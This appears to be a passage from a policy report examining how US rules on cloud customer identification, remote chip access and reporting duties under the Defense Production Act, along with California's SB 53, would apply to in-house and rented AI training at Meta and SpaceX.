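Meta is an ordinary customer for the chips it rents, so Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to it. At the price per chip-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June, Meta's first CoreWeave contract would cover roughly 50,000 chips. If they all worked on a single training run, each as fast as the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, they could reach 10^26 operations in about two months. That is roughly half the time that Heim and colleagues' more cautious estimate would imply.

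For a customer this large, though, crossing the threshold is very weak evidence of frontier training. The scheme counts chip-hours regardless of whether Meta is training a frontier model, ranking advertisements or answering questions from Muse users. Meta would set off the warning several times a year even if it trained nothing. Power and network readings might help CoreWeave tell these uses apart, but they can't yet do so reliably.

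Each provider also sees only its own part of Meta's computing. Meta could keep a large training run out of the providers' records without splitting it among them, by training in its own data centers and sending them other work. It might do this for speed and cost, without any wish to avoid oversight. If using rented chips brought reporting duties and using its own did not, Meta would have another reason to keep its most sensitive runs in-house.

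The providers aren't all independent of Meta, either. On July 1, 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell 10.8 percent and Nebius's 12.4 percent on news that Meta might sell computing itself, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Investors feared that Meta would compete with both companies and spend less with them. A provider that depends this heavily on one customer would probably hesitate to report it on weak evidence. Google depends on Meta much less, but it competes with Meta in AI models and advertising, so it could be too quick to report Meta.

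### The plan to sell capacity

In May 2026, while SpaceX was signing up Anthropic, Zuckerberg said that selling computing to outsiders was "definitely on the table" for Meta. On July 1, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). The plan was still in development and could change. Dina (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg* on July 9 that Zuckerberg had since said such a business "makes sense".

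Anthropic was the first possible customer to emerge. In mid-July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* that Meta and Anthropic were discussing a lease. The Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic* puts the amount at "up to" $10 billion over two years, while The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) puts it at "more than" $10 billion. Both articles rely on the same New York Times report, so they aren't independent sources, and $10 billion is best read as a rough figure.

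Spread evenly, $10 billion over two years is about $417 million a month, a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June. At the chip-hour prices in SpaceX's contracts, that would rent between about 50,000 and 108,000 chips. Even about 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months at the per-chip speed of the Llama 3.1 405B run. Meta would then hold useful records about one of its main rivals. The deal would barely change Meta's position, because $5 billion a year is less than 4 percent of its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

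Meta does not appear to have signed a customer for its data centers by October 22, 2026. Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, wrote that day that Meta had "no outside renters to share the cost" of them. This evidence is weak because it is a passing remark in a stock-market article published the day after Meta's results. Meta could have signed a contract that had not yet brought in any money.

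Meta's accounts would probably show a large contract once payments began. In the second quarter Meta reported $59.4 billion of advertising revenue and $1.0 billion of "other revenue" from its apps, with no separate line for cloud services. The lease under discussion with Anthropic would bring in about $1.25 billion a quarter, which would more than double other revenue if Meta reported it there. A much smaller tenant could go unnoticed, since other revenue had already grown by 73 percent in a year without any known cloud business.

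### Raw capacity and access to a model

The plan Bloomberg described has two parts, computing power and access to AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Plans Cloud Business to Take on Big Tech Rivals* (2026). クラウド Watch's *Metaがクラウド外販事業に進出？* (2026), a Japanese analysis, compares the first part to CoreWeave and the second to Bedrock, an Amazon service that runs finished models for customers.

A customer that rents raw capacity controls the machines and installs its own software. It can train a new model on them, and Meta would see mainly how many chips it used and for how long. A customer that buys access to a hosted model sends text and gets an answer back, while Meta picks the chips, runs the code and charges by the amount of text. This customer can't use the service to run its own training program, however much it spends.

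A rule for infrastructure as a service would naturally cover the first kind of sale, but it might well not cover the second, because the customer never gets a machine to program. That limit would be sensible in a rule about who trains frontier models but poor in a rule about misuse, since someone can use a hosted model to plan a cyberattack without buying much computing.

Some services fall between the two. Many hosted-model services offer fine-tuning, in which the provider trains the model a little further on the customer's behalf, using examples the customer supplies. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model, so a threshold set for frontier training runs would not cover it. A definition based on whether the customer controls the machine would not cover it either.

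Zuckerberg seems to prefer selling AI services over computing power. On the July 29 earnings call, he said Meta expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly", according to Fortune (2026). By intelligence he meant Meta's advertising system, AI agents that answer customers for businesses, a planned personal assistant and paid access to its models. If Meta follows that preference, it could build a large business with outside customers, few or none of whom it would have to check under a rule for cloud providers.

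If Meta rents out raw capacity, some of it could be capacity that Meta itself rents. For example, if Meta sublet chips it rents from CoreWeave to another developer, CoreWeave would correctly report Meta as its customer, and only Meta's records would identify the company training a model. A rule requiring providers to report their customers would therefore have to cover resellers too.

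## US customer identification rules applied to Meta and xAI

A regulation that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would make customer verification a legal requirement. Neither appears to have taken effect by December 2026. Both concern foreign customers, but Meta, SpaceX and all of SpaceX's known tenants are American, so the government would learn almost nothing from either measure about how Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic trains its models.

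### What Commerce proposed in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024. The proposal would carry out two presidential orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and quickly moved to new ones. He directed Commerce to make server providers identify their foreign customers. President Biden's order of October 2023, the source of the 10^26 reporting threshold, directed Commerce to make providers also report foreign customers who train large AI models.

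Under the proposal, a provider is any US person or company that offers infrastructure as a service. A provider must have a customer, because the service has to be "offered to a consumer". The service must also supply processing, storage or networks, and let the customer run software of its own choosing. Renting whole machines to one customer counts, so SpaceX's and CoreWeave's big chip contracts would qualify. BIS wanted a broad definition, and wrote that it would cover even services that speed up the delivery of web pages. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope".

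American resellers count as providers too, which partly solves the subletting problem. If Meta rented chips from CoreWeave and sublet them to a foreign developer, Meta would have to identify that developer. If it sublet them to an American one, it would only have to establish that the developer was American.

Each provider would write a customer identification program. The provider would collect a new customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and use them to decide whether the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or has "substantial control" over it. If they are all US persons, the rules would stop applying to that account. Otherwise, the provider would have to verify identities before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer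 last uses it.

Those records would normally stay with the provider until law enforcement asked for them. Each year, the provider would send Commerce a certification describing how its program works, how many customers it has, and which tools it uses to detect large training runs.

Training runs have a separate reporting rule. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would give a provider 15 days to report a foreign customer's transaction that "results or could result" in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty applies once the provider knows of the transaction, and knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't escape it by declining to ask. The report would contain:

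- the customer's identity and ultimate owner
- the estimated number of operations, the type of chip, and the expected start and end dates
- how the customer protects the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years

The proposal does not set the number of operations at which a model must be reported. Commerce left that threshold to later rules, which it could update as the technology changed. This is sensible because training runs grow quickly, but nobody can tell from the proposal alone which runs would count.

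In one of the text's worked examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign one, on computers in a building that a third company owns. The company doing the training has to report, but the building's owner does not. By the same reasoning, the Blue Owl funds that own most of the Hyperion venture would have no reporting duty, even if Meta trained a model there for a foreign customer.

The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a foreign developer signed a contract as large as Reflection AI's $6.3 billion deal, and the government treated the whole contract as the transaction, the maximum civil penalty would be $12.6 billion. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If a provider has a good program against abuse, Commerce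 could exempt it from the identity checks but not from the training reports.

### A proposal in limbo

Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal. Comments closed on April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists the proposal as "processing consultation" from that day and shows no later step. The proposal is also missing from the BIS agenda highlights in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). An agency can leave a rule off its agenda without withdrawing it, so the proposal is most likely pending but dormant as of December 2026.

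The legal basis for the training reports has also weakened, because Biden's order telling Commerce to require them has been revoked. Trump's 2021 order remained, so Commerce could still finish the identity checks, but it would have to find another justification for the training reports or drop them.

### Extending export controls to rented chips

The House bill instead uses export controls, which traditionally apply when someone ships a chip or transfers it abroad. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left Chinese companies free to rent chips, the gap that Egan and Heim's proposal addressed.

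The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports and transfers. No license would be required under the bill until Commerce wrote rules specifying which customers and chips need one. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the text and the floor debate of January 12, 2026, in which every speaker supported the bill. The House then passed it 369 to 22.

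Four senators, two from each party, had introduced their own version in December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | any foreign person | governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Through what | any network connection | infrastructure as a service only |
| From where | anywhere other than the chip's location | outside the United States |
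| Finding by Commerce | the use "could pose" a serious risk | the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | none | 10 years after enactment |

Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern", and listed the same four countries. His description matches the Senate text. The House text would also let Commerce control a French or Japanese customer's access if it found a serious enough risk.

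The Senate version went to the Banking Committee the day it was introduced and seems to have stayed there. The House version doesn't appear to have become law either. In June 2026, two House members introduced another bill to address the same gap, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

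Commerce has since closed part of the gap without waiting for Congress. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The license requirement applies to the movement and use of the chips, which existing law lets Commerce control.

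The threshold is low compared with frontier training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. At the rate Heim and colleagues assumed, 750 H100s would take about 20 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because Commerce counts data centers that share work over a network together.

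This rule probably doesn't cover Colossus or Meta's main sites. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule targets data centers in "third countries", and chips that stay in Tennessee or Ohio are not exports. The rule's background section leaves some doubt, because it refers to data centers "wherever located". The rule would matter if SpaceX or Meta built a site abroad and rented it to a Chinese company. Using that site to train Grok or Muse would not trigger the new data-center control, because neither developer has its headquarters in a listed country.

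### Five transactions

The table applies the 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act to five cases, as if both were in force. The first four cases resemble things Meta and SpaceX already do, and the last is hypothetical.

| Transaction | Who checks whom (2024 proposal) | What the government learns about training | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trains on its own site | nobody | nothing | no customer to license |
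| Meta rents from CoreWeave | CoreWeave checks that Meta is American | nothing | no effect |
| SpaceX trains Grok | nobody | nothing | no customer to license |
| SpaceX rents to Anthropic | SpaceX checks that Anthropic is American | nothing | no effect |
| SpaceX rents to a foreign developer | SpaceX verifies the developer and its owners | who is training, how much, when, and how securely | Commerce could require a license |

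When Meta trains on its own computers, nobody holds an account. The proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider, and Meta doesn't contract with itself. If Meta opened a cloud business, it would have to identify outside customers and file yearly certifications, but its own training would still involve no account.

SpaceX is already in that position because it has tenants. Under the proposal, it would have to tell Commerce what tools it uses to detect large training runs, but it would not have to mention its own largest run. Its chip lease with the Valor company wouldn't change this. SpaceX manages those machines, so the lease is probably not infrastructure as a service, and even if it were, SpaceX would be an American customer.

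CoreWeave would have to verify Meta's claim to be American, which is easy for such a well-known company. After that, it would have nothing to report, even if Meta used CoreWeave's chips for a training run far above 10^26 operations. The same applies to SpaceX when Anthropic trains on SpaceX's chips.

American companies with a foreign beneficial owner are an odd exception. BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean. If it included running the company, the rules would cover an American developer with a foreign chief executive but not a competitor doing identical training under an American chief executive. That distinction makes some sense for catching front companies but has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

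Suppose that Mistral, a French AI company, rented as many chips from SpaceX as Google does, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 49 days. If the model met Commerce's conditions, SpaceX would have to report the deal within 15 days, so the government would probably learn of the run before it finished. The House bill would also let Commerce require a license if it judged the risk serious enough, while the Senate bill would allow this only if Mistral had ties to one of the four listed countries.

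The House bill could in principle apply to in-house training when a developer's own foreign staff connect remotely. Its definition of remote access requires a foreign person, a network connection and a controlled item, but not a sale. A French engineer who logged in from Paris to a Meta cluster in Ohio would meet that definition. Commerce would still have to find a serious risk and write a rule. The House debate was about adversaries gaining access to American technology through the cloud, so the bill's reach into in-house training looks more like a side effect of broad drafting than a plan to oversee Meta.

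### Removing one limit at a time

If Commerce kept the 2024 proposal but required reports on all customers, American or foreign, CoreWeave would report Meta's large runs on rented chips, and SpaceX would report Anthropic's. Nobody would report runs for Grok, or for a Muse model that Meta trained in its own data center, because those runs have no cloud provider.

If Commerce kept the focus on foreigners but extended the reporting duty to companies that train on their own computers, Meta and SpaceX would still have nothing to report, because both are American. The only new reports would come from foreign developers that ran their own clusters in the United States. To learn of large runs in all five cases, Commerce would have to both extend the duty and drop the focus on foreigners.

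Commerce can't remove the foreign limit by editing the proposal, because both executive orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president act against threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. A duty to report ordinary domestic training would need a different legal basis.

The focus on foreign customers fits the purposes of these rules. Executive Order 13984 was about hackers whom American investigators struggled to identify, and the House bill is about customers who rent what they are not allowed to buy. Meta and SpaceX are easy to find, and American courts can order them to hand over records. The foreign focus is a problem only if policymakers also expect these rules to serve domestic safety, as Egan and Heim intended their scheme to do.

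### When the provider is also a rival

SpaceX rents computers to companies whose models compete with Grok. Under the 2024 proposal, it would have to collect information about any foreign competitor among its customers and pass it to Commerce. If Congress extended the rules to American customers, SpaceX would have to do the same for Anthropic and Google. In either case, it would not have to report its own training.

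The training report would add more sensitive details to the usage records that SpaceX already has. The expected end date of a run would help SpaceX guess when a competitor planned to release its next model. Handing over the security answers would be worse, because they would show a rival how a tenant protects its weights and where that protection had failed in the past four years.

The proposal would require providers to keep the records from outsiders and from employees who have no need to know, for example by encrypting them. But each provider would write its own procedures, and the proposal does not specifically bar providers from using what they learn to compete. Providers could also share threat information with one another, and several of the largest either develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do.

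A provider could also misuse the checks against a rival. The proposal lets the provider restrict an account while it verifies the customer, which could delay the rival's training run by weeks. False reports would be illegal, but the provider could still be excessively cautious, and the "could result" standard is loose enough to justify a lot of caution. Voluntary reporting, as in the Cloud Security Act, seems even riskier in this respect because the provider would choose which suspicions to report.

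One possible response is to keep the sensitive details from the provider. SpaceX would send Commerce the tenant's identity, chip count and hours, which SpaceX already has. The tenant would send its training dates and security practices directly to Commerce in confidence. Commerce could still compare the two reports and ask about any mismatch. Little would be lost, because SpaceX has no good way to check a tenant's security claims without access to the tenant's systems.

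Another option is to separate the staff who handle these reports from the staff who build models, and have an auditor check the separation. BIS asked for comments on requiring audits, and the proposed text would let Commerce request an audit. Separating staff could work reasonably well at Google, which runs its cloud service as a separate business. It would be less convincing at SpaceX, because Musk takes a direct part in both the cloud contracts and Grok's development.

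The government would learn nothing about Grok under either arrangement. SpaceX would also have to report its own training runs, on the same form and by the same deadline as its tenants' runs. This would be fairer to the tenants, but SpaceX would still be reporting on itself.

The tenants could provide a partial check, though. If Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI each told Commerce how much of SpaceX's capacity they had rented, Commerce could subtract the total from the sites' capacity to get an upper limit on the computing available for Grok. SpaceX could not then plausibly report a run above that limit or claim that tenants were using chips they had never received. The limit wouldn't show whether SpaceX had used the remaining capacity for one frontier run or for many small jobs. At a Meta site with no outside tenants, the limit would be the site's full capacity.

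## The US plan to make cluster owners report directly

Section 4.2(a) of Biden's October 2023 order also told the Commerce Department to require reports directly from companies that were training or planning very large models, and from anyone who held a very large computing cluster. These duties applied to American and foreign companies alike, whether or not anyone was renting the chips, so they covered in-house training at Meta and xAI. The duties lasted about a year before Trump revoked the order, and Commerce never finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine.

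### One duty for models, another for computers

The first duty fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), developers had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
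- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

The test results were due for any such model the company had developed, even one it had not released. This matters for a developer like Meta, which could use a model internally for months before outsiders heard of it.

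The second duty required any company, person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Possession is a good test when ownership is complicated. SpaceX possesses the chips it leases from the Valor company, and Meta possesses the chips it runs in Hyperion's buildings, whoever owns the buildings.

Biden set interim thresholds for both duties. In September 2024, BIS proposed slightly different ones in the Federal Register (2024):

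| | Order, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | more than 10^26 operations | the same |
| Run on mainly biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations | the same, but in a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Network between machines | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
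| Site | a single data center | no such limit |

The last change could matter for Prometheus, which Meta planned to spread across its own buildings, tents and leased halls. Meta could have treated each data center as a separate cluster under the order, but under the proposal, machines in different buildings could count together if the links between them were fast enough. However, BIS still referred to "data center networking" and did not explain whether that included links between sites.

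### The Defense Production Act

The cloud-customer rules rest on emergency powers against foreign threats. Biden instead based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to ensure that American industry can support national defense. That law is not limited to foreign threats.

Section 705 of the Act lets the president require reports and records, inspect "premises or property", and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It specifically allows studies of what US industry can do for national defense, which Congress has defined to include critical infrastructure, homeland security and space. The president had already delegated the section 705 powers to Commerce, which had delegated them to BIS.

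BIS said AI models belonged under this law because makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI into their products, and the government needed to know which companies could supply it. BIS said the government also needed to know whether the models were reliable and well protected against attack, and had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

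Heim and colleagues had suggested direct inspections for developers that act as their own compute provider, and the inspection power in section 705 appears to offer a legal basis for them. BIS quoted this power in its proposal but planned to use only notices and written questions.

### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

Under the proposal, a company would have to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do either within six months. Notices would be due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete a response that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer requests for clarification, with extensions possible.

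After reporting an activity, a company would have to keep filing for the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing new to report. This would help the government keep track of a developer between large projects. A company that failed to file could face a demand for the information or criminal prosecution, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). But the Act's own criminal penalty is only a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for Meta, though the prison term might do more to deter executives.

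The questions had to cover the same subjects as the order's first duty and other information about safety, reliability and national security. BIS left a cluster's location and computing power off the list of required subjects, even though the order called for both. It could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive.

The six-month forecast was probably the most useful part of the proposal. xAI built the first cluster at Colossus II in 91 days. If a company decided on a similar project and started building on April 16, the day after a deadline, its next notice would be due on July 15, one day before the cluster was ready. But a company would normally plan such a project well before starting construction, so the forecast in an earlier notice should have included it.

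A developer could have started training the day after sending its notice, without approval from BIS, and BIS would have had no deadline for sending its questions. If the developer started training when the questions arrived, a large cluster could have finished a run of 10^26 operations before the answers were due.

The wording also left a gap for chips that change use. A company would have to give notice when it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster. If Anthropic gave up its capacity at Colossus, this requirement would not apply to SpaceX, because it had held the chips all along. BIS would learn about the change only from a new training plan or an answer to one of its questions.

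### Would 100,000 H100s count?

The answer depends on the numerical precision the chips use. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits, and it works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 1,979 trillion at 8-bit.

At 16-bit precision, 100,000 of these chips have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1 percent below the threshold. At 8-bit precision, their peak is 1.98 × 10^20, almost twice the threshold.

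At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| Precision | Combined peak, operations per second | Above the cluster threshold? | Run at 40% of peak | Run at 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^19 | no, just short | 29 days | 39 days |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^20 | yes | 15 days | 19 days |

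The 8-bit times are optimistic because developers usually keep some of the arithmetic at higher precision, and chips often reach a smaller share of their 8-bit peak. Heim and colleagues' more cautious estimate would give 54 days for the same run.

BIS did not specify a precision, but it referred to a cluster's "theoretical maximum" speed for AI training, which suggests the fastest format in which the chips can train a model. Developers have trained large models partly in 8-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 H100s would probably have met the threshold. A company that trained only in 16-bit could still have argued that a cluster of that size was about 1,100 chips short.

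The result also depends on two details of how BIS counts operations. BIS specified speeds "without sparsity", a feature that lets some chips skip part of the work when enough of a model's weights are zero. Nvidia also advertises speeds that assume sparsity, and using those would double the 16-bit figure and put the cluster well above the threshold. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. If it counted as one, even the 8-bit peak would fall just below the threshold.

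The first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, was a real example. In September 2024, while the order was in force, Musk announced that it was running. The order didn't mention precision or exclude sparsity, so xAI would have had a weaker argument for not reporting the cluster than under the proposal. Meta's two Llama 3 clusters were each less than half the threshold size, even at 8-bit precision. The training run for Llama 3.1 405B was also below the threshold for training runs, so size alone wouldn't have required Meta to report the run or the clusters.

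The two thresholds are fairly well matched. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, needs about 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations. A developer with a cluster half that size could do the same run in about two months, and would have to report the run but not the cluster.

If a company trains in-house, the government could also use a cluster report to estimate the limit on the company's computation and check its other statements against that limit. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. If the company reported no large run in that period, BIS could ask how it had used the chips.

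### What companies told the government in 2024

BIS started collecting information before a regulation was in place. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers now had to share safety test results and report large clusters.

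By October, companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their large clusters and their plans to train powerful models, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024). The White House did not name the companies or publish their answers, so the public doesn't know whether xAI reported Colossus or what Meta wrote about its clusters.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. The range is surprisingly wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry, but it suggests there were few enough companies for BIS to follow up with each one.

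The survey depended on BIS knowing whom to ask. That was easy with Meta and xAI, but an unfamiliar company could have built a cluster without receiving a questionnaire. The proposed regulation would have required companies to report without being asked, which is a big improvement if in-house developers become more common.

### Objections to the proposal

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act provides emergency powers, that AI was not an emergency, and that the reports would continue indefinitely. Earlier uses of section 705 had mostly been one-off studies of particular industries, including a BIS study of AI in 1994.

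Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, defended the rule's legality. He wrote that nothing in section 705 limits it to one-off surveys, and that presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes other than military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis in 2000 and 2001. He noted that a lawsuit would probably have to come from a company subject to the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for changes, but neither had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

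Bullock's reading of the law seems stronger than the foundation's, because Congress wrote section 705 so broadly. But the companies' decision not to sue is weak evidence that the rule was lawful. A developer might decline to sue because the reports are a small burden, or because it wants good relations with the government. Even the Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

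Trade groups were more concerned about the work involved. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. CCIA (2024), which represents technology companies, called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports to be due once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended annual reports, because each would need input from engineers, safety testers, business forecasters and lawyers.

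The trade groups may be right about the hours, but the burden would still be small. Ten times BIS's estimate would be 3,330 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees. Annual reports would save some of that work, but a company could build a cluster and finish several training runs between reports. A better way to reduce the burden would be to let companies confirm that a previously reported cluster was unchanged, as CCIA also suggested.

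Leaks are a more serious concern. The reports would reveal future training plans and how companies protect their weights, which would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Even the short first notice would show that a company planned a very large run in the next six months. BIS promised to treat the information as confidential, and the Act bars disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defense. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and CCIA fairly objected to sending reports by email.

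The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) questioned whether BIS should use computing thresholds at all. The center, a technology policy think tank, argued that some models that need a great deal of computing may pose little risk, while a more efficient model could be dangerous well below 10^26 operations. It wanted BIS to base thresholds on performance instead and update them as models improved. It also worried about open-source projects, where it can be unclear who owns or possesses a model.

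A performance threshold wouldn't work for a six-month forecast, because nobody can measure a model's performance before training it. The forecast needs a threshold based on something developers know in advance, such as roughly how much computing they plan to use. A performance test could still be useful later, to catch dangerous models that fell below the computing threshold. BIS also expected to update its numbers as the technology changed, so they were less fixed than critics suggested.

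It was also unclear what counted as one training run. BIS defined training as any process in which a model learns from data, including later adjustments with human feedback. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model initially and another 5 × 10^25 to improve it. The developer would exceed the threshold only if these counted as one run. CCIA asked for clearer definitions and a consistent way to measure computing. Both would be especially important for in-house training, where the company that counts the operations also decides whether it has to report.

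Some supporters wanted BIS to go further. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of chips. It was written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* similarly recommended letting company staff and third parties report voluntarily. These measures would give BIS an independent way to check what Meta or xAI reported. A registry, for example, could show that a company held 200,000 chips when it had reported 100,000.

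### After the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending its instruction to collect the reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. BIS doesn't appear to have finalized its proposal, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists as not enacted.

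The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps section 705 in force, a president could probably order another survey like the one in January 2024 without a new law. Another president could end it just as quickly, which is a good reason to put the reporting duties in a statute.

Trump took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government will develop a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and use it to identify "covered frontier models". This is close to the performance threshold that the Center for Data Innovation wanted. But companies "may" use the process, and the Congressional Research Service describes the order's approach to oversight as voluntary.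 The tests also require a finished or nearly finished model, so they can't give the government early notice of a new cluster or training run.

The closest bill in Congress is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing program and provide information on request. The bill would cover Grok and Muse if they exceeded that threshold, whoever owned the chips. It would not restore the separate duty to register clusters, so the government might still not learn about a new site until a developer had trained a model there. As of December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law.

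## Laws that bind the developer itself: California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that imposes duties on AI developers regardless of who owns the computers they use. SpaceX can't avoid these duties by training Grok at Colossus, nor can Meta by moving a training run from rented chips to its own. But whether the duties apply depends largely on how much computation went into training a model, and for in-house training the developer supplies that figure.

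### Triggers and penalties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it (Goodwin, 2025). It covers any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run that it intends to exceed that amount (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SpaceX therefore couldn't escape these duties by putting Grok's developers in a small subsidiary.

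A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The developer must also publish a report with each new model it releases, and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

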